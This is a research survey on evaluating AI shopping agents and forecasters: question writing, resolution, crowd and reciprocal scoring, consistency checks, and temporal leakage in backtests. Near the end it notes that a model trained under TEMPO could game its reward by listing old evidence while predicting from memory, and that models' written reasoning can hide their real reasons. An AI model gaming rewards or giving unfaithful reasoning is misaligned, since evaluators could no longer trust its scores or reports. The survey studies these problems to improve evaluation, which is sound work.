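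In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues argue that "shopping has no single 'right' product" and mostly test for influences that shouldn't matter. They built a mock online shop showing eight products in two rows of four, and randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings and labels.

Some of their tests do have one right answer. The latest models they tried almost never failed to follow an instruction about budget, colour or brand. But when eight listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o failed to pick it 71.7% of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always picked it. GPT-4.1 failed to pick a slightly cheaper listing about 9% of the time. Choosing at random from eight listings would fail 87.5% of the time.

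In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner, where it would have had a 4.5% chance of being chosen. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to prefer the third and fourth. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. The table shows how other changes would affect a product that a model otherwise chooses 10% of the time.

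| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

A sponsored label slightly lowered a product's chance of being sold, although real sponsored products often get a better position as well. The shop's "Overall Pick" label had a far larger effect. The experimenters assigned the labels at random, so this endorsement carried no information about quality, but the models could not detect this. Following an endorsement is reasonable in a real shop, but a preference for the top row is harder to defend.

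All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current models. The method still suits a decomposition experiment because it needs no answer key for the choice itself. Workers who score one laptop at a time never see a layout, so splitting the task should remove the effect of position. It wouldn't remove the effect of the labels unless the experimenter hid them.

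### An experiment still to run

Nobody appears to have published a decomposition experiment scored on product choices. In 2019 Andreas Stuhlmüller, then Ought's president, said Ought hoped to move on to questions like the one about laser eye surgery, but it ended its factored evaluation experiments that year. Most of the decision studies above had no independent answer key. The shopping-agent tests do have answer keys, but they don't compare splitting a choice into parts with judging it as a whole.

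A first experiment could combine published test results for 20 laptops with 30 invented buyers, each of whom gives fixed weights to the criteria. A program would calculate each laptop's total score for each buyer. The experimenter would keep only the pairs of laptops with a clear winner and assign one expert to defend each laptop. One group of judges would see the whole dispute, while each judge in the other group would score a single criterion. Using the same laptops for every buyer would produce hundreds of items without testing new products, though items that share a buyer or a laptop wouldn't be independent.

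The experimenter could make the task harder by describing the buyer's habits instead of stating the weights, or by revealing some preferences only when a judge asks, as Du and colleagues do. This would test whether a scheme can infer an invented buyer's preferences. For real buyers, the best answer key might come from lending each one both laptops for a month and asking which they would keep.

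## Writing forecasting questions and waiting for the answers

Later events can settle a forecast without an expert panel or a buyer's profile, but only if the question makes clear which events count. "Will the central bank loosen its policy soon?" leaves both "loosen" and "soon" undefined. If the bank makes one small interest rate cut eight months later, judges who said 90% and 10% can both claim to have been right.

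### What a usable question contains

A usable question has a closing date, a named source for the answer, a rule for judging every possible outcome, and an answer that isn't nearly certain in advance. In forecasting, a question's resolution is the ruling on how it came out. If nobody can resolve the question as written, the experimenter has to annul it (withdraw it from the test).

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, give the example of a question about whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023. The answer was "yes" only if the rocket left the launch pad intact and under its own power, so an explosion on the pad would have meant "no". The vague question about the central bank needs several repairs of this kind:

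| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| "Soon" has no end | Set a window from 1 April to 30 June 2027, in UTC |
| "Loosen" could mean a rate cut, bond purchases or a hint in a speech | Count only the main policy rate |
| Nearly everyone expects at least one small cut from the present 4.00% | Ask whether the rate will reach 3.50% or lower |
| Nobody knows where to look up the answer | Name the bank's own announcements, with two news agencies as a backup |
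| The bank may announce a cut in June that takes effect in July | Count the date of the announcement |
| The bank may abolish its main rate | Annul the question if this happens before a qualifying cut |

The finished question reads: "Between 1 April and 30 June 2027 (UTC), will the central bank announce a main policy rate of 3.50% or lower?" The other rules go underneath.

Some words are hard to define. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tells the language models that write its questions to replace such words with something countable. One of its examples replaces a war between China and Taiwan with more than ten missiles fired within 24 hours. This makes the answer easy to check, but a naval blockade without missiles would count as "no". The experimenter should therefore make sure the substitute still covers what matters.

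FutureSearch also asks for questions on which two good forecasters could reasonably differ by 20 percentage points, ideally with a probability between 30% and 70%. It avoids share prices because anyone can derive a forecast from the options market, and further research rarely improves on it. In a decomposition experiment, a share-price question would mostly test whether a worker can find the right web page.

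### FutureSearch's automated question set

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher et al., 2026) describes how FutureSearch used language models to write, check and resolve a large set of questions. The researchers all work for FutureSearch, which sells forecasts and forecasting tools, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the system works.

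They started with 2,500 seed texts, mostly news articles but also 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies. Models with web access generated up to seven rough questions per text and then added precise rules to each, which gave 14,073 drafts. In earlier trials without web access, the output had included made-up sources and a question about whether a space mission would fly in 2025, when the organisers had already postponed it to 2026.

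Other models then rated each draft on quality, ambiguity and whether an AI system could resolve it later. Only drafts with the top rating on all three were kept. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one draft in nine.

Bosse and colleagues resolved the questions using three copies of Gemini 3 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.5 as a fourth opinion on the 131 questions where the copies disagreed. The models resolved 436 questions as "yes" (29.1%) and 1,058 as "no", and annulled five. The surplus of "no" answers comes partly from questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, which almost never happened. Always forecasting 29% would give a Brier score of about 0.207, a better baseline than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The best model scored 0.134.

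An expert forecaster then carefully resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand and found that the models had made four errors. They had given two wrong answers and had answered two questions that should have been annulled. In all, three of the 100 needed annulment. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one, and the named sources for the other two didn't publish the required figures.

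Even a few errors in the answer key matter, because they hurt confident forecasters' scores most. A forecaster who always assigns a 95% probability to the actual outcome has a Brier score of 0.0025. If 2% of the answers in the key are reversed, the score rises by 0.018 to 0.0205. For a forecaster who always assigns 70% to the actual outcome, the increase is only 0.008. For comparison, Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 on the full set was 0.015.

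Questions are especially risky when nothing seems to have happened. One asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list under certain orders. The Gemini models got it wrong because they treated the lack of search results as evidence that the Treasury hadn't done so. That reasoning works for an invasion, which newspapers would report, but not for an entry in a government database.

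Resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, even with AI help. At that rate, the whole set would take about 325 hours, but an experiment with 200 questions would need only about 43. For a test of that size, it seems worth having a person check every answer.

### How the set compares with Metaculus and ForecastBench

Metaculus is a forecasting platform where people write and edit the questions. About 30% of its yes-or-no questions resolve "yes", close to FutureSearch's share. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, and Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of theirs need annulment. They call their rate better than human curation, but its 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the two rates may not differ. All their questions also closed within about three months, whereas Metaculus questions can run for years, which leaves more time for problems to arise.

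Outside forecasters who rated 149 of FutureSearch's questions judged them less favorably. They accepted 112 (the paper prints 122, which doesn't match the percentage it gives), called 25 trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public test of AI forecasters, avoids writing most of its questions by hand. It takes market questions from prediction markets and platforms such as Metaculus. A program generates dataset questions from a database using templates, and later reads the answers from the same database. One such question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Each dataset question has eight closing dates, from seven days to ten years ahead.

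Templates take little effort to use, but Bosse and colleagues object that they produce trivial questions or ones whose outcomes depend on each other. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, questions the relevance of some topics, such as chess players' ratings. It also notes that Metaculus's AI benchmark had only 48 questions for comparing models with people. Questions about one-off events are probably better for a decomposition experiment, because a templated question, such as one about next month's protests in Niger, gives two experts little to argue about besides the past trend.

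### From October to January

FutureSearch's set took almost four months from the first draft to the final scores, although its questions had short deadlines.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 September to 2 October 2025 | Models write and filter the questions |
| 15 October | The window for most events opens |
| 21 to 27 October | Models gather evidence for their forecasts |
| 31 December | The window closes |
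| 15 to 22 January 2026 | Models resolve the questions |

An experimenter working at this pace could finish about three rounds a year. Suppose workers keep misreading instructions about how to pass on evidence. In a test with fact-checked claims, the experimenter could score the verdicts that evening, rewrite the instructions and try again the next day. With forecasts, the experimenter would see the low score in January and have to wait until spring to score the new instructions.

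The delay also makes it hard for judges to learn. The experimenter can show a judge the verdict on a factual claim right after the session and explain what they missed, but a judge who gave an event an 80% chance in October has probably forgotten their reasons by January. Judges also need feedback on many forecasts, because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was reasonable. In a three-month experiment, all of that feedback may come after they have finished.

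New AI models also come out during the wait. Gemini 3 Pro was released near the end of 2025, after FutureSearch had collected its evidence. Bosse and colleagues could still include it because they had saved GPT-5's research from October. They gave the new model this research and a false date, so part of the study became a test on past questions. ForecastBench has a shorter delay but still waits 50 days before ranking a new system, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). GPT-5 entered on 31 August 2025 and wasn't due on the leaderboard until 20 October.

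### Short-dated questions

The simplest way to shorten the wait is to ask about events in the next week or two. ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard lists a system once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days. The institute that runs the benchmark says its analysis found these early rankings robust. Metaculus runs a series of short-term questions called MiniBench, and 54% of the developers it surveyed found the series valuable for improving their systems.

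This is reasonable evidence that ten days of results predict fifty days on similar questions, but not much evidence about other kinds of question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the preliminary board leaves out market questions. On the full board at the time, human superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. Epoch AI explains that a perfect score on this scale is 100 and an uninformed guess scores 50. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, but the difference between the two boards is documented.

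The experimenter should include a question only after its closing date, even if the event happens on the second day. Halawi and colleagues note that when a question asks whether something will happen by a certain date, an early resolution means that it did happen. Scoring only the questions that resolve first therefore favors forecasters who give high probabilities. Suppose 100 events each have a 30% chance of happening within three months. After one month, about ten have happened, and only those questions have answers. On them, a forecaster who gave every event 90% has a Brier score of 0.01, while one who correctly gave every event 30% has 0.49 (lower is better). At the end of the three months, their expected scores on all 100 questions are 0.57 and 0.21.

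### The crowd's forecast as a provisional key

Many platforms average their users' forecasts, and an experimenter can score a scheme by its distance from this average while the question is still open. If the scheme says $p$ and the crowd says $c$, the provisional score is:

$$S = (p-c)^2$$

If the crowd's forecast equals the true probability, $S$ is the expected Brier score minus the part due to chance, so it ranks schemes correctly. ForecastBench's original 2024 design used this score for market questions that were still open. Karger and colleagues reasoned that crowd forecasts move towards the truth as the closing date approaches.

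The crowd's forecasts were a good guide to accuracy when models were weak. On 914 test questions, Halawi and colleagues measured a Brier score of 0.149 for the crowd and 0.179 for their own system, which could search for news. The best model without search scored 0.208.

The provisional score is misleading when a scheme's forecast is more accurate than the crowd's. Suppose the crowd says 60% and the true probability is 80%. A scheme that forecasts 80% gets a provisional score of 0.04, while one that copies the crowd gets a perfect 0. But the first scheme has the better expected Brier score, 0.16 compared with 0.20.

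*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of Metaculus's research, describes how Metaculus tuned the instructions for GPT-4.1 to bring its forecasts closer to the crowd's. Forecasts made with the new instructions were closer to the crowd's than those made with the old ones, but on more than 350 live questions they earned 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 under the old instructions. The summary offers several untested explanations, including that the crowd forecasts were out of date.

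Some platforms encourage stale forecasts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that under a common scoring rule, a forecaster who knows nothing about a question scores better by copying the crowd than by skipping the question. People who copy rarely come back to update, so the crowd's average reacts slowly to news. Prices on betting markets react fast, but sometimes to false news. In 2017, an obscure outfit published a poll that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow. The price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then finished the day at 70. An experimenter who used the price as the answer key while it was low would have given worse scores to forecasters who ignored the poll.

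If the crowd's forecast serves as the answer key, workers in a decomposition experiment must not see it. The market price can also affect scores after a question resolves. According to *The copier line*, ForecastBench now measures a market question's difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due.

### Consistency across related questions

If someone gives a rate cut a 60% chance and no cut a 50% chance, at least one forecast is wrong, and nobody has to wait until June to know it. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten such rules into scores. Writing $F$ for the stated probability, three of the rules are:

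$$F(A) + F(\text{not } A) = 1$$

$$F(A) \le F(B) \quad \text{if } A \text{ implies } B$$

$$F(A)\,F(B \mid A) = F(A \text{ and } B)$$

The score for breaking a rule is the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For the first rule it is:

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{F(A)\,(1-F(\text{not } A))} + \sqrt{(1-F(A))\,F(\text{not } A)}\right)$$

Forecasts of 60% and 50% give a score of about 0.01, the level at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. Forecasts of 70% and 50% give a score of about 0.043.

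Among the tested models, the less consistent ones also tended to have worse Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including ones on conditional probabilities, but other checks were not very informative. However, the models ranged from small open ones to OpenAI's o1-preview, and a more capable model is likely to be better at both arithmetic and forecasting. Two schemes built on the same model could differ in consistency without differing in accuracy.

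Consistency is also a poor target. Someone who gives a cut a 90% chance and no cut a 10% chance passes the first check whatever the bank does. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts to make them consistent with one another. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks the system was built for, but not on others, and they were no more accurate.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, show that forecasts can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. When they asked a language model without special training to reconcile related forecasts, it removed every inconsistency they measured, but the Brier score got 4% worse. A model they trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the reasoning,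 the improvement was only 2.7%. The improvement therefore came largely from using the evidence behind the conflicting forecasts, which a check on the probabilities alone ignores.

Decomposition experiments suit these consistency checks well because the experimenter can give a question and its opposite to separate workers, whose probabilities should add up to 100%. A single worker who sees both questions can pass by subtracting the first answer from 100%. If a check fails, the experimenter knows where to look for a misread question or missing evidence, months before the outcome is known.

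### Reciprocal scoring

Some questions have no answer within a usable time, or no observable answer at all. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose rewarding forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. With a squared penalty, someone who predicts $p$ when the other group's median forecast is $m$ would score:

$$R = (p-m)^2$$

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce accurate forecasts. The forecasters need a way to coordinate without talking to each other. If each team expects the others to aim for the truth, its best guess about their answer is its own estimate of the truth.

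In the paper's first study, the researchers randomly assigned forecasters to different methods on questions whose answers would later be known. The group using reciprocal scoring was as accurate as the group scored on real outcomes, and both were more accurate than a control group. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a correlation, but the study covers only questions that resolved soon enough to check. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends the method for long-range scenarios, where nobody can yet test whether it works.

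Reciprocal scoring cannot correct a mistake that the whole group makes. It also discourages people from using information that others lack. A forecaster who has read an obscure document and puts the chance at 80% scores best by answering 50% if everyone else will say 50%. Shared mistakes are a worse problem with AI models, since copies of one model can predict each other's answers very well while all being wrong. If a decomposition experiment uses reciprocal scoring, the other group should therefore consist of skilled people or models from different companies, and its members should do their own research.

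### AI forecasters against skilled humans

In the newest results, the best AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions that resolve within a few months. In four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, a team of Metaculus's professional forecasters scored higher than a team of the best AI systems each time, although one of the gaps could have been due to chance (p = 0.079). Metaculus (2026) projected in February that models would overtake its professionals by mid-2027. In May, *AI forecasting in 2026* still ranked the professionals above every individual system.

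The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for a difference was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. Superforecasters may still be better than those other systems, by a margin the data were too noisy to confirm.

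The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts for how hard each set was, but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. According to *The copier line*, the superforecasters' market score is based on only 57 resolved questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that several AI systems enter every two weeks, so one of them will eventually beat the human score by luck. The institute planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

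On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winning developer spent less than 150 hours on his system. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the cup covers only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, had already compared such results to exhibition matches.

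*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a later overview from Astral Codex Ten, concludes that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions. It considers their skill unproven on forecasts years ahead and on AI progress, which both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. It also doubts their skill on conditional questions, such as how likely a recession is if the central bank raises its rate. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Decomposition experiments should test this weakness directly, because splitting a forecast often means asking one worker how likely an event is if another event happens first.

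## Backtesting on questions already resolved

A backtest lets an experimenter score forecasts without waiting for outcomes. The experimenter takes questions that have already resolved and lets the forecaster use only what people knew at an earlier date. In October 2026, for example, an experimenter could set the forecast date to 1 March 2026, ask whether the central bank would cut its rate by the end of June, and score the answers the same evening.

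Backtesting has seven steps: setting the forecast date, selecting the questions, restricting the evidence, choosing a model whose training ended before that date, making the forecasts, scoring them, and testing for temporal leakage. Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can happen through the questions, the evidence and the model.

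### Fixing the date

The forecast date should fall well before anyone could have published the outcome. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) allowed evidence up to the day before each question's recorded resolution. One of its 300 questions concerned a race in Monaco, and a report of the race was dated the last permitted day, so the forecaster could read the result without breaking any rule.

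Using one forecast date for every question can also let a single event have too much effect on the scores. Suppose a forecaster in September 2024 faces a hundred questions about American policy in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A forecaster who treats one candidate's victory as certain will do very well half the time, and may then beat a more careful forecaster who allowed for both results. Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate test periods, each with its own forecast date, so that no single event dominates.

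### Questions that give away their answers

Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the question had been resolved by the time of a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. They found it in at least 3.8% of the questions that Halawi and colleagues used, such as "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" In another dataset, PROPHET, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for the same reason. As with live questions, the remedy is to use a question only after its closing date. The central bank question qualifies because it closed at the end of June.

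Questions written after the event can subtly give away their answers. Some researchers save time by having a language model turn news articles into questions. But newspapers report what happened much more often than what didn't, and in detail. One question in such a set asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a forecaster who knows how the set was made can safely answer "yes".

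To see how far such shortcuts go, Paleka and colleagues took a small language model from 2021, which predates the outcomes, and trained it on the questions without any documents. Their main text reports accuracies above 80% on yes-or-no questions from one news-based set, and their appendix reports up to 80% on the same set's four-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. On questions people wrote for the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, the same model scored 55% and 59%. This test takes little compute, so an experimenter can run it before using any set of questions.

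Adding versions of the questions altered to have the opposite answer removes some of the bias, but the questions remain oddly specific. Question sets built from news articles also miss events that stopped being newsworthy. If a company closes in early 2025, few later articles will prompt a question about its revenue that autumn, although that would have been a reasonable question to ask forecasters in 2024.

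### Evidence from before the date

Most backtests let the forecaster search the web with a date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the filters of two search engines on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. A language model wrote 10 to 20 queries per question, and the filter was supposed to exclude everything from after the question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question, and a language model then rated how much each page revealed about the answer.

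| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave a major clue | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The ratings are imperfect. They matched human ratings exactly for 76% of a sample, though most of the disagreements were between neighbouring levels.

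The pages leaked later information in several ways. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. A 2016 article about North Korea contained nothing recent, but a box of related articles on the same page mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. A page about NATO gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023, so checking the dates printed on pages isn't enough to prevent leaks. A page can also reveal an answer by what it omits. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

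The order of search results can also leak later information, because a present-day search engine ranks the old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic. Filtering pages by their content can't fix this. A simple keyword search avoids the problem but usually finds worse evidence.

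El Lahib and colleagues then measured how leakage affected forecasts. On 93 yes-or-no questions, an open model from OpenAI had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.244 without documents, 0.242 with clean documents and 0.108 with documents that gave a major clue or the answer. They had chosen questions for which the search had revealed the answer, and the last condition left out the clean documents, so the average improvement from leakage would be smaller in an ordinary backtest.

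Ma and colleagues added a second filter, in which a language model reads each search result and removes information from after the cutoff date. This model sees the result and the date but not the question, so its choice of what to remove can't depend on which answer the evidence supports. Four forecasting models scored between 41 and 46 out of 100 without search and between 56 and 61 with both filters. With only the date filter, they scored 12.65 to 16.35 points higher than with both. The 27 model configurations in the main test differed by at most 11 points, so the second filter affected scores more than the choice of model did.

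Not all of that increase is leakage, because the second filter also discards harmless material such as published schedules. An audit of 10,000 results that had passed both filters still found facts from after the cutoff in 137 of them (1.37%).

Clean evidence helped Ma and colleagues' models a lot, but it didn't help the model that El Lahib and colleagues tested. The forecast date is one likely reason. Much more relevant news exists the day before an outcome than on the day a question opens, which may be months earlier.

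### A model that doesn't remember the outcome

A language model may have read about the outcome during training. Ma and colleagues therefore test a model on a question only if

$$\kappa \le \chi < \tau$$

where $\kappa$ is the date the model's training data ends, $\chi$ is the forecast date and $\tau$ is the date the question resolves. For the central bank question, a model with data up to January 2026 qualifies and one with data up to April does not.

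The rule depends on an accurate value of $\kappa$. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish training cutoffs to tell users when answers become unreliable, and don't guarantee that a model has no later information. GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was in November, it correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi to 15 November. They could not confirm that this was leakage, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting and the model could have guessed the day.

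Using only questions that resolved after the model's release date is safer than using those that resolved after its training cutoff, provided the developer doesn't later add recent facts to the system prompt. But this leaves fewer questions, and the gap between training cutoff and release has been shrinking.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, measured models' knowledge cutoffs directly by asking them multiple-choice questions about American inflation, share prices and interest rate decisions for each month from 1999 to 2026. They left out numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's value, and adjusted the interest rate score because "unchanged" is usually right. After these changes, guessing would score about 27%. They define the measured cutoff as the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays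 above the midpoint between 27% and the model's accuracy for 2015 to 2020. For a model that scored 77% on those years, the midpoint would be 52%.

GPT-5's measured cutoff matched its stated one, the third quarter of 2024. The measured cutoff for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated one. Stated cutoffs in this test were generally no earlier than the measured ones, so the worry raised by Paleka and colleagues may not apply to most models. The method assumes that a model's knowledge of monthly statistics ends when its knowledge of other events does, but a model that can't give the exchange rate for a certain month may still be able to name the winner of an election held then.

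Telling a model to forget what happened probably doesn't make an older question a fair test of forecasting. Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the previous month. The share of answers that presented the outcome as known fell from 39% to 1%, but accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on Metaculus questions. Nine models did better on questions from before their training cutoffs than on later ones, and instructing them to use only older knowledge removed 48% of that advantage, even though their written reasoning showed almost no sign of newer knowledge. Models trained to reason at length kept an advantage of 0.086 in Brier score, compared with 0.064 for the others. Part of the remaining advantage may be legitimate, since training data also covers more of the background to events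 from before the cutoff.

### Estimating how much leakage improved the score

Many researchers look for leakage by comparing a model's results before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show why this doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions that had resolved after their cutoffs, so no model could remember an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score, because their background knowledge was fresher for those questions. Zhang and Stadie prove that researchers can't distinguish this effect from leakage using forecasts and outcomes alone, however many questions they have.

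The quantity they want is the inflation $B$, the average amount by which leakage lowers the Brier score on questions from before the cutoff. In their model of how memory acts, leaked information moves a forecast some fraction $w$ of the way from its honest value to the outcome. The remaining error is then $1-w$ times as large. Since the Brier score squares the error, an honest score of $b_0$ becomes $(1-w)^2 b_0$, and leakage improves it by:

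$$b_0 - (1-w)^2 b_0 = b_0\,w(2-w)$$

Suppose the honest forecast for an event that happened is 40%, which scores 0.36. A vague memory with $w = 0.5$ moves the forecast to 70%, which scores 0.09. A weight of one half therefore gives three quarters of the possible improvement. The formula implies that leakage improves the score most on surprising outcomes, where the honest score is poor. It assumes that leaked information never misleads.

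There are two ways to estimate the inflation, each of which needs something from outside the backtest:

| Method | What it calculates | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Jump at the cutoff | The sudden rise in Brier score between questions resolving just before and just after the cutoff | The cutoff is correct, and honest skill changes only gradually around it |
| Clean comparison model | The model's rise in Brier score from before to after its cutoff, minus the other model's rise on the same kinds of question | The other model has no leakage on any of the questions, and its honest skill changes with time in the same way |

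In an invented example of the second method, a model scores 0.14 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, a rise of 0.06. A comparison model with an earlier cutoff goes from 0.19 to 0.21, a rise of 0.02. The inflation is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04, and the adjusted score for the older questions is 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18. The first method measures leakage only near the cutoff, so it can't correct the score for the whole backtest without further assumptions.

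Zhang and Stadie tested these methods by creating leakage on purpose. They trained two copies of a model on the same material, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions and the other's left them out. The copy trained on the outcomes scored better, and its advantage grew with the number of documents per question, from zero with no documents to 0.063 with 64. The jump method detected the leakage at the right date, but its estimate of 0.052 was about twice the true average of 0.024. Most of the documents reported "no" outcomes, so the copy trained on them became biased towards "no", which hurt its forecasts after the cutoff and made the jump bigger.

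Among current models, GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff under one version of the method, based on 60 questions before the cutoff and 339 after. In a comparison with other models, the jump was smaller, at 0.034, and not significant. Five more models had raw scores that looked suspicious, but comparing each with a matched model showed no significant leakage. However, these tests could not reliably detect inflation smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5 by 0.015 on FutureSearch's questions, so leakage too small for these tests to detect could still determine which of two forecasters appears better.

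### Finding the statements that leaked

Instead of correcting the total, an experimenter can look for leaked statements in the reasons a model gives. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split these reasons into single claims and search for the earliest date at which each claim was public. They then measure how much each claim affected the forecast. The measure is its Shapley value, the average change in the prediction score when the claim is added, over every order in which the claims could appear. If $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of claim $i$, and $\ell_i$ is 1 for a leaked claim and 0 otherwise, the leakage rate is:

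$$\text{leakage rate} = \frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

Suppose a forecast of the rate cut rests on a leaked claim about May's inflation figure and a valid claim about January's. The leaked claim alone improves the score by 0.3, the valid one alone by 0.1, and both together by 0.3. The leaked claim adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, an average of 0.25. The valid claim adds 0.1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, an average of 0.05. The leakage rate is 0.25/0.30, or 83%, although only half the claims leaked.

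Three models had leakage rates of 1.0% to 5.2% without search and 4.7% to 13.1% with date-filtered search on questions from before their training cutoffs. On questions from after the cutoffs, search raised the rate from below 1% to between 16.7% and 18.5%. The models couldn't have memorized those answers, so the retrieved documents must have caused the increase.

The same researchers built TimeSPEC, a forecasting system that checks the claims, searches again if any have leaked, and writes the final forecast using only the approved claims. It reduced leakage on the older questions to 0.8–1.8%, and accuracy (one minus the Brier score) fell by at most 1.5 percentage points compared with unchecked search. On the newer questions, leakage was still 2.7–4.2%.

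The method assumes that the stated reasons are the real ones. Li and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, because their models did too well on old questions even though the reasons they wrote contained almost no forbidden facts. TimeSPEC's final step doesn't remove this risk, because the model that writes the forecast still has its memory.

In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) train a model to choose valid evidence itself. The model answers each training question several times and lists its evidence with dates. If any of the answers contains a leaked claim, the reward for each answer is $e^{-0.5n}$, where $n$ is its number of leaked claims, so an answer with none gets 1 and an answer with one gets 0.61. The reward depends on the quality of the prediction only when none of the answers contains a leaked claim. On tasks about shares, athletes' salaries and court cases, leakage fell from 2–13%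 to 0.6–3.7%. Predictions improved by 6–13% where good earlier evidence existed.

The training assumes that the dates are right and that the model uses the evidence it lists. A model that remembers an event's outcome could earn the full reward by listing old evidence while basing its prediction on what it remembers. The test cases came from a period both models could have read about, so some of the improvement in their predictions may come from memory.

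### Why splitting a forecast can leak more

All these problems can affect any backtest. A decomposition experiment has an additional one, because more sub-questions usually mean more searches. If each search leaks with probability $\lambda$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one leak in $k$ searches is:

$$1-(1-\lambda)^k$$

| Searches | Chance of a leak at 2% per search | At 5% per search |
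|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 4 | 8% | 19% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% |
| 20 | 33% | 64% |

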